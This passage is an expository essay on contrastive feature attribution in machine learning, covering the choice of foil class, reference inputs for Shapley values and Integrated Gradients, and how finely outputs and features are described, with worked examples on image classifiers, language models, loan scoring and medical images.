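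The difference can be large. In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a 73% probability of being a "northern fulmar" and 22% of being a "black-footed albatross". Blurring the pixels that counted against "albatross" should have raised its probability. When ordinary Grad-CAM picked the pixels, the probability fell to about 1%, because much of the bird was important for both classes, though it counted more towards "fulmar". When the weighted contrast picked them, the probability rose to about 84%.

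In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the main experiments with their own code. In one test they kept only the pixels that favoured the second most probable bird species, and measured its probability relative to the top species. That relative probability rose from 29% to 46% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 76% with the weighted contrast, close to the original results. They could not reproduce the look of the published heat maps, and they found an incorrect equation and a wrongly reported setting.

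They also describe the results as "very expected", since the tests measure changes in probability and one of the methods follows the gradient of the probability. This seems right. The experiments show that logits and probabilities have different explanations, but they don't show that one kind is better. Wang and Wang themselves found that explanations of logits were better at locating objects, and they recommend choosing between the two depending on the purpose.

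Eriksson and colleagues also found that the contrast tends to matter less when one class dominates. For images where the second most likely class had a probability below 10%, keeping the positive pixels from either method gave nearly the same result. They suggest that the many improbable classes cancel each other out. A confident prediction alone doesn't produce this effect. The animal classifier gives "husky" a probability of 96%, but it has only two other classes, which don't cancel out, so the contrast still changes the scores.

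### Weight of evidence

A logit difference measures how much more probable one class is than another once the model has seen the input. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, separate the part of this that comes from the input from the part that was there beforehand. They use a quantity called the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised:

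woe(h/h′ : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

Here e is the evidence, h is a hypothesis and h′ is its rival. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever, compared with 20% of people with a cold and 80% with pneumonia. The weight of a fever is then log 4 in favour of flu over a cold, and log 1 = 0 for flu over pneumonia.

By Bayes' rule, the log odds after the evidence are the log odds beforehand plus the weight of evidence. If colds are eight times as common as flu, and a fever is four times as likely with flu as with a cold, a fever reduces the odds in favour of a cold from 8:1 to 2:1. The fever is evidence for flu even though the patient probably has a cold. A score that combines the prior odds with the weight of evidence could hide this.

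The weights of several features can be added together, as long as each weight takes into account the features already counted. If fever and chills tend to occur together, whichever is counted first gets more of the credit, but the total stays the same.

A model may have too many classes for one useful contrast, so the method explains a prediction in steps. It might first explain why the model favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then why it favoured flu over the other viral diseases. Where no natural grouping exists, the algorithm looks for a group that includes the predicted class and that the evidence strongly favours over the other remaining classes. It also penalises groups whose size is far from half the remaining classes, so explaining a prediction among k classes takes roughly log k steps. The algorithm then chooses the foils and tends to pick those against which the evidence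 is most decisive, though a user may be wondering about a closer call.

The main weakness is that the formula needs the probability of the features given the class, while most classifiers compute the probability of the class given the features. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the classifier's predictions, and the explanation is only as faithful as this model. They tested the estimates with a classifier and a second model that both treated features as independent within each class, so the test doesn't show how accurate the estimates are when that assumption is false.

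Ten machine learning practitioners also tried the method. Most struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, but seven correctly used the stepwise explanations to answer questions such as why the model had not predicted certain classes.

### Keeping only what separates two labels

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the contrast inside the network. In a typical text classifier, the earlier layers turn a text into a list of numbers, h. Each class has its own list of weights, w, and its logit is the dot product w·h, the sum of each number times its weight. Subtracting the foil's weights from those of the predicted class gives a direction, u. The method keeps only the part of h that lies along it:

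u = w_A − w_B

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

The rest of h adds equally to both logits, so it can't affect which of the two is higher.

The animal classifier can stand in for the last layer of such a network, with h = (1, 1, 1). For husky rather than shih-tzu, u is (0, 2, 2), u·h is 4 and u·u is 8, so C(h) is (0, 1, 1), which no longer includes the muzzle. The husky logit falls from 7 to 4 and the shih-tzu logit from 3 to 0, so the gap between them is still 4.

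In a real network, the numbers in h aren't labelled "muzzle" or "ears". Jacovi and colleagues test whether a feature matters to a contrast by removing it, either by masking words or by deleting information from h, and then projecting what remains onto u. They measure how far the predicted class's share of the two classes' combined probability falls. The projection doesn't change this share, because it preserves the difference between the two logits, so in practice the method amounts to removing a feature and measuring how that difference changes.

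The choice of foil can greatly change the result. One of the models predicts people's professions from short biographies. Masking names and pronouns in biographies that the model had labelled "paralegal" lowered the share by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", 1.2 against "accountant" and 0.02 against "composer". About 91% of the paralegals in the data are women, compared with 38% of the attorneys. An auditor who checked for gender bias using "composer" as the foil would find almost no effect.

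Another model predicts whether one sentence follows from a second, contradicts it or does neither. Such models tend to predict "follows" when the sentences share their main words. Jacovi and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap on a scale from −1 to 1. They found an effect of 0.433 on the choice of "follows" over "neither", but only 0.006 on the choice of "follows" over "contradicts".

Jacovi and colleagues also looked at highlights that the method produced without a foil. In their examples of model errors, these usually matched the highlights for one of the possible foils, most often the correct answer. They suggest that explanations without a stated foil may contain an implicit one. The examples are weak evidence for this, since there are only a few and each has just two possible foils. However, the softmax formula gives an independent reason to expect an implicit foil when a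 method explains probabilities.

### Why this word rather than that one?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it chooses one each time it extends a text. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) examines why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing". An explanation of why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying" points to "dog", while an explanation of why it chose "barking" rather than "walking" points to "stop".

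One of their methods erases each input word in turn:

score of word i = (fall in the target's output when i is erased) − (fall in the foil's output when i is erased)

If erasing "dog" lowered the output for "barking" by 3 and the output for "crying" by 1, "dog" would get a score of 3 − 1 = 2. "Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" applies the same subtraction to two gradient methods.

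The scores were tested on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. For example, the word "teenagers" makes "Many teenagers were helping themselves" correct and "Many teenagers were helping herself" incorrect. For both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally agreed better with the grammatical evidence than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always do better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. However, the test favored contrastive scores because each sentence pair already contrasts a right word with a wrong one. The test also assumes that the models rely on the words that grammar makes relevant.

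Language models raise a further difficulty because each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", its choice of "noir" depends both on "black" and on the French words it has already written. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured this dependence for a model answering 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. These scores explain each token given everything before it, including earlier tokens that already reflect the question, so they don't show that the question mattered less to the answer.

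Nguyen proposes that every attribution should state the score it explains, the output, what it holds fixed, how the model generates text and which features can receive credit. Nguyen treats logits and probabilities as different scores but doesn't list the foil separately, which leaves some room for confusion. The example questions about ordinary language models use log-probabilities, which contrast a token with the entire vocabulary, while the standard set-up for the experiments explains the token's logit, which doesn't contrast it with any other token.

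### Explaining real failures

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues tried contrastive attribution on mistakes that language models make on widely used benchmarks. They collected failures from small versions of the open model Qwen3. For each failure, they looked for a wrong token (the target) and a better alternative (the contrast token). They then used a version of LRP to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits to the words of the input.

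In each pair, the target was the earliest token at which the model left the path to a correct answer. Four other language models each proposed a target, and human annotators checked the proposals on which at least two agreed. The contrast token was the original model's highest-ranked alternative that would have put it back on a correct path. If none of the top ten tokens qualified, Tan and colleagues consulted a larger Qwen3 model, and if that failed, they looked for a suitable token by hand. They also required the target's logit to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which makes the target at least 2.7 times as probable.

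| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for AI agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Most failures therefore never reached the attribution stage, usually because they had no suitable contrast token. This ruled out about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. The question "why this token rather than the right one?" has no answer if no single token would have corrected the output. Tan and colleagues suggest that future work could contrast whole phrases or reasoning steps instead.

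In most of the remaining cases on every benchmark except MATH, an attribution heat map of the input was enough to reveal a pattern. According to an appendix, there were 57 usable cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, far fewer than the rates in the table imply, and the heat map was sufficient for 34 of them. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The heat map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not made the comma less likely, though it did in a larger model.

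Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained, even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the network's layers. Given "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" to continue, one model predicted 0 as the next digit instead of 1. A heat map can show which input digits influenced this prediction, but not where the multiplication went wrong.

Deciding whether a heat map is informative also requires judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on how to classify only 47% of the EvalPlus cases and 50% of the MATH cases, although agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% after they discussed the categories. The evidence that the scores pick out influential tokens is firmer. In a test on 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring tokens, fewer than two on average, always stopped the model from preferring the wrong token.

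Tan and colleagues also tried three other contrast tokens in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten most important input tokens stayed the same, and they conclude that their findings don't depend much on the exact contrast token. This supports their procedure, but it doesn't show that the choice of contrast token rarely matters. Their alternatives would all have been plausible corrections, so the contrasts were much alike, unlike those with "crying" and "walking".

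### Who chooses the foil?

A benchmark has known correct answers, which greatly narrow the choice of foil. Without a benchmark, the tool's developer usually chooses the foil by choosing which score to explain, unless the user names one. The logit compares a class only with itself at the reference input. The probability adds a comparison with all the other classes, max contrast adds one with the runner-up, and the weight-of-evidence algorithm forms groups of classes to compare as it runs. The resulting heat maps look alike and don't show which comparison was used.

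Weighting the alternatives by probability is a sensible default for someone who wants to know what else the model nearly predicted, but it works badly for someone worried about an unlikely alternative. Suppose a diagnostic model gives flu a probability of 90%, a cold 9.9% and meningitis 0.1%. An explanation of the flu probability would then give the cold 99 times as much weight as meningitis, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from it about why the model gave meningitis such a low probability.

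Users may also assume a foil without saying so. Jacovi and colleagues point out that people tend to read explanations contrastively and may have a different foil in mind from the one the explanation uses. Someone who sees the muzzle ranked first for "husky" could wrongly take it as the reason the animal classifier didn't choose "shih-tzu". A tool could reduce this risk by showing the foil next to the scores and letting the user change it.

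Some models turn images into lists of numbers instead of assigning them to classes, and similar images get similar lists. Lin and colleagues let the user supply one set of images as a corpus and another as a foil, then score each pixel by how much it makes the image resemble the corpus rather than the foil. In their experiments they drew the foil at random from the training images, so they were implicitly asking why an image resembled, say, dogs more than it resembled a typical training image. *DiffCAM* (2025) similarly compares an image with a reference group, which can be all the other classes, a single class or any chosen set of examples. The examples can even come from the image's own class, so one could ask how a husky differs from other huskies. That question compares the image with other inputs and involves no alternative output.

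## Reference inputs: compared with what?

The animal classifier's scores have so far measured changes from a blank image. Suppose the starting point is instead a photograph of a cat with blue eyes and pointed ears. The husky logit is 4 for the cat photograph and 7 for the husky photograph, a difference of 3 points, all due to the muzzle. The new scores are therefore (3, 0, 0), compared with (3, 2, 2) for the blank image and (3, 1, 0) for "husky rather than cat". Blue eyes favour "husky" over "cat", but they don't help explain why the husky logit is higher for the husky photograph than for the cat photograph, because both animals have them.

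Anyone who computes an attribution has to choose a reference input, whether or not they also choose a foil. Many papers call this input a baseline or background.

### Where the reference enters the formulas

The Shapley value, the allocation rule behind SHAP, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added. For a model with d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

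where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With three features, for instance, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, because feature i comes first in a third of the orders.

The reference doesn't appear in this formula. It enters through the value function v, which has to give an output for an incomplete set of features. A bank's model needs a number for income and can't simply leave it out, so something has to take its place. The simplest solution is to fill in absent features from one reference input x′:

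v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

The model then receives the actual values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. This defines the single-reference value function. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the resulting scores Baseline Shapley.

Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from the reference to the actual input:

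IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way along the line. The integral is the output's average sensitivity to feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance feature i has moved. The reference therefore appears twice, in that factor and as the start of the line. The method needs a model whose output changes gradually. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) point out in *OperatorSHAP* that every feature gets zero if the output is a series of flat steps, such as a yes-or-no decision made by a threshold. Their method extends Shapley values to models of physical processes such as air flow, and its users still have to supply a baseline.

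Both sets of scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Both also give zero to any feature that has the same value in the actual input and the reference, so the choice of reference can rule features out regardless of how the model uses them. With an all-black reference image, for example, a black pixel always scores zero, even if it belongs to a black cat and the classifier relies on it.

### A match and some oxygen

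A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen. If x₁ is 1 when there is a match and x₂ is 1 when there is oxygen, then f = x₁ · x₂ is 1 when there is a fire and 0 otherwise. The actual input is (1, 1), and three different references give three different explanations of the fire:

| Reference | Match | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Neither match nor oxygen (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Oxygen but no match (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
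| Match but no oxygen (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, if the match comes first, the output stays at 0 until the oxygen arrives and raises it to 1, so the oxygen gets all the credit. In the other order, the match gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each feature gets 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives the same result. At a fraction α of the way along the line, both features equal α, so the output's sensitivity to each is also α, and the average of α between 0 and 1 is 1/2.

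In the other two rows, only one feature differs from the reference, so that feature is assigned the whole change. Sarpong and Commey use the same function to compare the first and third rows, and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison. The second row is the rangers' explanation of the forest fire, and the third is the Venusians'.

The even split in the first row also depends on the rule for dividing a joint effect, but the other two rows have no joint effect to divide.

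### From one reference to many

Often no single input stands out as the right comparison, and developers use a whole group of inputs, such as all past applicants for a loan. The interventional value function fills in the absent features from a randomly chosen member of the group and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Many papers call this the marginal value function. In the fire example, suppose the group is ordinary days in a forest, when there is always oxygen and a 1% chance that someone lights a match. The match then scores 0.99 and the oxygen 0. This is almost exactly the rangers' explanation, but it comes from the data, and nobody has to decide to treat oxygen as a background condition.

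In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) show that Shapley values computed against a group of reference inputs are the average of the values computed against each member. They therefore interpret an attribution as a contrast between the input and the group. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also describes ways to interpret Shapley values as contrastive statements.

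Averaging the comparisons can hide a feature's effect. If an applicant's income earns them 10 points more than half the group and 10 points fewer than the other half, income's average score is 0, although it matters in every comparison. Keeping the separate comparisons reveals this, and Merrick and Taly also use them to compute confidence intervals for the average.

Comparing an input with each member of a group and averaging the scores is also different from comparing it with the group's average member, unless the output is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose half the reference cases have only a match and half have only oxygen. Averaged over the group, the match and the oxygen each score 1/2. But the average case, which is not a real situation, has half a match and half the oxygen. Its output is 1/4, which leaves 3/4 to explain, so each feature scores 3/8.

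Merrick and Taly show how much the make-up of the group can matter with a model that recommends movers to a removal company. The model recommends only men who are good at lifting. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1, and the scores depend on the group as follows:

| Reference group | Being male | Lifting well |
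|---|---|---|
| The actual applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All four combinations, equally common | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two features identically, so Merrick and Taly regard the unequal scores in the first row as an artefact of the applicant pool. But they don't recommend the second row as a general solution, because unusual or irrelevant inputs can dominate a group in which every combination is equally common.

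"Artefact" seems too harsh. Nine applicants in ten are men, so being male does little to set this man apart, and the first row correctly reflects that. But a score of 0.05 would be a terrible answer for someone checking the model for discrimination, because the model rejects every woman. That person should compare the man with a woman who lifts equally well. The output for her would be 0, and being male would get the full score of 1.

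Some changes of reference group matter less. *RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference as long as the two have similar distributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats results from different distributions as estimates of different Shapley values, rather than as better and worse estimates of the same one.

### The copied feature

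The third option is the conditional value function, which averages the model's output over the cases that share the actual values of the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

According to Sarpong and Commey, the interventional and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent of each other. A copied feature shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a lender's data record income twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the model reads only the first column, so f = x₁. Both columns have an average of 0, and for this applicant both are 1. The two value functions are

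| Columns that count as present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only in the third row. The interventional version sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ at random from other applicants, which gives an average output of 0. Column x₁ therefore adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). The conditional version uses only applicants whose x₂ is 1. Their x₁ is also 1, because x₁ is always a copy of x₂, and their outputs are all 1. Whichever column comes first therefore adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2).

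A model that reads only x₂ has interventional scores of (0, 1), and one that averages the two columns has interventional scores of (1/2, 1/2). The conditional scores are (1/2, 1/2) for both, as they were for the original model, because all three models give the same output for every applicant who could apply. The interventional scores differ because they depend on the models' outputs for applicants whose two income columns disagree, and no such applicants exist.

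SHAP has involved both approaches since the beginning. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing conditional Shapley values, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used the conditional version to define SHAP in 2017. But KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from their 2017 paper, uses the interventional version.

Merrick and Taly showed the problem using a second hiring model, which recommends every man and no women. For the same man, the conditional scores are 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting well, even though the model ignores lifting. Everyone in the pool who lifts well is a man, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. The interventional scores are 0.10 and 0. Merrick and Taly object that the conditional scores make a model that relies entirely on sex look as if it relies equally on both features.

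Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model trained on records from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional scores also gave credit to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) reports a related objection from Janzing and colleagues (2020), who used a simple linear model to show that conditional scores can fail to separate correlated features that affect the output differently.

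Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when every patient has a unique value for every feature, the matching group shrinks to the patient in question as soon as one feature counts as present. All the features then get equal scores, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. The usual remedy is to count similar values as matches, but the scores then depend on how similar we require the values to be. These estimation problems don't show that the conditional question is a bad one.

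Supporters of the conditional version have a serious objection to interventional scores. *shapr* argues that these scores rely on implausible combinations of features that were absent from the training data, where the model's output has little practical relevance. In the example with two income columns, the model may use x₁ rather than x₂ only by an accident of training. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly says that single-reference and interventional methods overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure.

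The objection doesn't apply to every purpose, however. The discrimination test for the removal company compared a man with a woman who lifts equally well. No such woman is among the applicants, but an auditor would still want to know how the model would treat one, because she might apply later.

In 2020, Hugh Chen and colleagues asked in a paper's title whether explanations should be true to the model or true to the data. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, still describe the choice in these terms. The choice remains unsettled in practice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the interventional one aside. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that conditional scores reflect correlations in the data rather than the model's behaviour.

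Both sides can be right about the model. The answer is (1, 0) if someone wants to know which income column the model uses, and (1/2, 1/2) if they want to know how much they could learn about the output from each column. A person who mistakes the second answer for the first will wrongly conclude that deleting x₂ would affect the model.

In the conditional version, the reference group shrinks as features are added, while the interventional version uses the same group throughout. The conditional group might begin with all applicants, then include only those with the same income as the applicant being explained, and then only those with the same income and debt. This is why Merrick and Taly's method, which averages comparisons with a fixed group, can't reproduce conditional scores.

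### A refused loan

The choice of reference matters even for a model with no joint effects and nothing hidden. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 10 × income − debt + 4 × credit history

with income in tens of thousands of dollars, debt in thousands and credit history in years. The pass mark is 52. An applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $30,000 and a five-year credit history scores 40 − 30 + 20 = 30, and the lender refuses the loan.

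The average applicant has the same income, debts of $20,000 and an eight-year history. A typical applicant who only just passed has an income of $60,000, debts of $28,000 and a five-year history. Both score 52, so in both comparisons there is a gap of 22 points to explain:

| Compared with | Income | Debt | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 0 | −10 | −12 | −22 |
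| A barely approved applicant | −20 | −2 | 0 | −22 |

Because the score is a weighted sum, each entry is a weight multiplied by a difference from the reference input, and the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients agree on every entry. Yet the main reason for the refusal is a short credit history in the first row and a low income in the second, and each of these factors gets zero in the other row.

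Neither row shows what would be easiest for the applicant to change. The applicant could close the gap with an extra $22,000 of income, by paying off $22,000 of debt, or by waiting five and a half years. Someone who saw only the second row might not learn that a longer credit history would help, because the barely approved applicant has an equally short one.

Lenders in the United States have to make this choice when they refuse credit, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to disclose the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to select those reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, either of applicants who scored "at or slightly above the minimum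 passing score" or of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

This is still the current text. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programmes. A second rule, in May, mainly narrowed the collection of data on small-business lending, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Neither description includes any change to how lenders select their reasons.

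The lender in the example could therefore give its two main reasons as "credit history and debt" or as "income and debt", and either pair would follow a method that the commentary explicitly allows. The commentary also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason for the refusal. Together, these rules imply that the comparison group can affect which reasons are principal. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the comment doesn't require it to name the group.

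The commentary is stricter about which features can appear. The reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. If a lender's data contained a second income column that the model didn't read, conditional scores could give that column half the attribution, but the lender would find it hard to defend as a reason for refusal. On this point the regulation seems to favour attributions that are true to the model.

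### Replacements for words and pixels

Loan applicants have obvious comparison groups, but it is less clear what to compare a word or a pixel with. Whatever replaces the word or pixel can itself affect the model's output.

Lu examines a language model that correctly classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Researchers had proposed several rankings of the review's words, and the one that did best in Lu's tests put "confusing" first and "plot" second. Shapley scores also put "confusing" at or near the top but usually misplaced "plot", whether the replacement words were random or chosen to fit the rest of the sentence.

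Individual replacements show why. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 51%. When "practice" replaces "plot", restoring the original word makes the review look much less negative, so "plot" gets a score that points the wrong way. Lu tries to find a neutral reference by proposing replacements that carry no information about the label.

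The unwelcome score is still accurate for the comparison that produced it, because the model does treat "plot" as less negative than "practice" in that sentence. But nobody reading the explanation wanted to know how "plot" compares with "practice".

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar problem in medical images. People often use Integrated Gradients with an all-black reference, assuming that black means nothing is there. But in recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, low values can be a sign of disease, because a healthy oesophagus produces waves of pressure. A black reference matches those low values and so removes credit from the pixels a doctor cares about.

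They propose comparing each image with a healthy version of itself. They define a good reference as one that gives little evidence of the disease, looks like a realistic medical image and stays close to the original. They generate such images with either a variational autoencoder (VAE) or a diffusion model. With the VAE, they compress the image into a short code, adjust the code until the classifier predicts a healthy patient, and turn it back into an image. With the diffusion model, they add noise to the image and then remove it while steering towards a healthy result.

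They tested these references on three kinds of image in which experts had marked the diseased area. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside the marked area, so lower is better:

| Reference | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| All white | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
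| 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 images of healthy patients | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, VAE | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The healthy versions did best overall, although a blurred copy was about as good for chest X-rays. A second measure rates, from 0 to 1, how well the scores separate marked from unmarked pixels. The VAE scored 0.32 for the pressure recordings, compared with 0.19 for an all-black reference, and 0.45 for brain scans, compared with 0.39. For chest X-rays, the best healthy version and a plain white image both scored 0.15.

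Images of other, healthy patients helped much less than healthy versions of the same patient's image. This makes sense because two people's chests differ in many ways unrelated to disease, and the attribution can assign credit to any of those differences.

These results are good evidence that the new references help locate disease, but weaker evidence that the attributions are more faithful, for the same reason that finding objects was a weak test of early saliency maps. Suppose a classifier has learned that X-rays from one hospital usually show sick patients, and it recognises the hospital by a label in the corner. If the healthy version keeps the label, the label gets a score of zero, however much the classifier depends on it.

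Geiger and colleagues found a possible sign of this sort of gap between the marked area and the classifier's evidence. They made a map that gave credit only to pixels inside the marked area, then replaced pixels in order of their scores and measured the classifier's confidence. If the marked area held the classifier's main evidence, confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. They note that the altered images may instead have disrupted the classifier's predictions, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

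The better results depend on the classifier as well as on where the generator changed the image. When Geiger and colleagues used the difference between the original and its healthy version as the explanation, 87% to 97% of it fell outside the marked areas. Integrated Gradients reduced that share by giving less weight to changes that hardly affected the classifier. The method therefore works well for a doctor who trusts the classifier and wants to know where it found disease. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned a shortcut needs a reference without that shortcut.

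### What the choice does to the people who use it

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference affects the people who read the explanations. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differed in how they filled in absent features. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on subjects such as fraud, credit and maternal health. In each review, a participant saw one of the eight types of explanation or none, and decided whether the case was risky.

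No version of the explanation reliably improved the accuracy of the analysts' decisions. But compared with no explanation, the conditional version raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58%, and the version that used average values as its reference raised them by 49%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reasonably see this rise in confidence without better accuracy as a danger.

People also found some versions clearer than others. Using a reference of zero for every feature cut the odds of a "clear" rating by 43% compared with the average explanation. Drawing each absent feature separately from its own distribution raised the odds by 52%. One version limited the reference group to cases with particular model outputs, as a lender might compare a refused applicant only with approved ones. Its explanations concentrated on the fewest features, but it lowered the odds of a "clear" rating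 by 32%.

That last result may not count against comparisons with a carefully chosen group in general, because the analysts didn't know which reference was used. The experiment was blinded, and every version showed the same kind of bar chart, whether it compared a transaction with zero, the average transaction or a selected group. A bar showing that income counted against an applicant is hard to interpret without knowing whose income was the comparison. Explanations that name the reference might have different effects on both clarity and accuracy.

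## How specific the judgement and the features must be

Even after we specify an attribution's foil and reference input, we still have to choose how finely to describe the output and the features. Schaffer borrows an example from McDermott about the tennis player John McEnroe, who is tense and serves awkwardly. It seems wrong to say that his tension caused him to serve, since he would have served anyway, but right to say that it caused him to serve awkwardly. Both claims are about the same serve, but the second describes it in more detail.

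Contrasts account for much of this. "Serve" suggests a contrast with not serving, while "serve awkwardly" suggests a contrast with serving smoothly. Similarly, someone who asks why the animal classifier identified a husky may be wondering why it didn't identify a shih-tzu. Someone who asks why it identified a dog can't be wondering that, because a shih-tzu is also a dog. Asking about dogs also raises a new problem, because the classifier has no score for "dog".

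### Why a dog rather than a cat?

The classifier has one logit for husky and one for shih-tzu, so we have to combine them. The simplest way is to take the average:

dog = ½ (husky + shih-tzu) = 3M + B + P

dog − cat = 3M − P

The scores for muzzle, blue eyes and pointed ears are therefore (3, 0, −1). Pointed ears add 2 to the husky logit but count against "dog", because they add nothing to the shih-tzu logit. They therefore raise the average of the two dog logits by only 1, while they raise the cat logit by 2.

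Another way is to add the probabilities of the two breeds. The matching score is the log-sum-exp of their logits:

dog = log(e^husky + e^shih-tzu)

Subtracting the cat logit gives the logarithm of how many times more probable "dog" is than "cat". This score isn't a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's attribution depends on how we measure its effect. The table shows how far "dog − cat" falls when we remove one feature at a time from the image that has all three. It also includes a third option, using the higher dog logit.

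| Score for "dog" | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two logits | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Log-sum-exp of the two logits | 3.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Higher of the two logits | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The log-sum-exp scores are close to the scores of (3, 1, 0) for "husky rather than cat" because husky has about 98% of the probability that the classifier gives to dogs. If we instead use Shapley values and start from the blank image, the log-sum-exp scores become roughly (3.0, 0.7, −0.3).

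The log-sum-exp seems the best choice for explaining the classifier's probabilities, since it is the only one of the three that follows from them. The average is better suited to explaining how the classifier tells dogs in general from cats, because it weights every breed equally. But the average depends on which breeds the classifier includes. Suppose the classifier also had a poodle class, with a logit of 3M. The average would then give (3, −0.33, −1.33), even though the logits for huskies, shih-tzus and cats had not changed. The log-sum-exp scores would change less, to about (3.0, 0.8, −0.2).

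Both groupings give answers that are consistent with the answers to more specific questions, so consistency can't decide between them. The answer for "husky rather than cat" should be the sum of the answers for "dog rather than cat" and "husky rather than dogs in general". With the average, those two answers are (3, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1), which add up to (3, 1, 0). With the log-sum-exp, they are about (3.0, 0.9, −0.1) and (0, 0.1, 0.1), which add up to the same total. Anyone who asks about dogs therefore has to say which grouping they mean.

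### The pigeon and the scarlet target

We also have to choose how specific the features are. The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because it was scarlet or because it was red?

Yablo's answer is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, sets out a simplified version of the argument:

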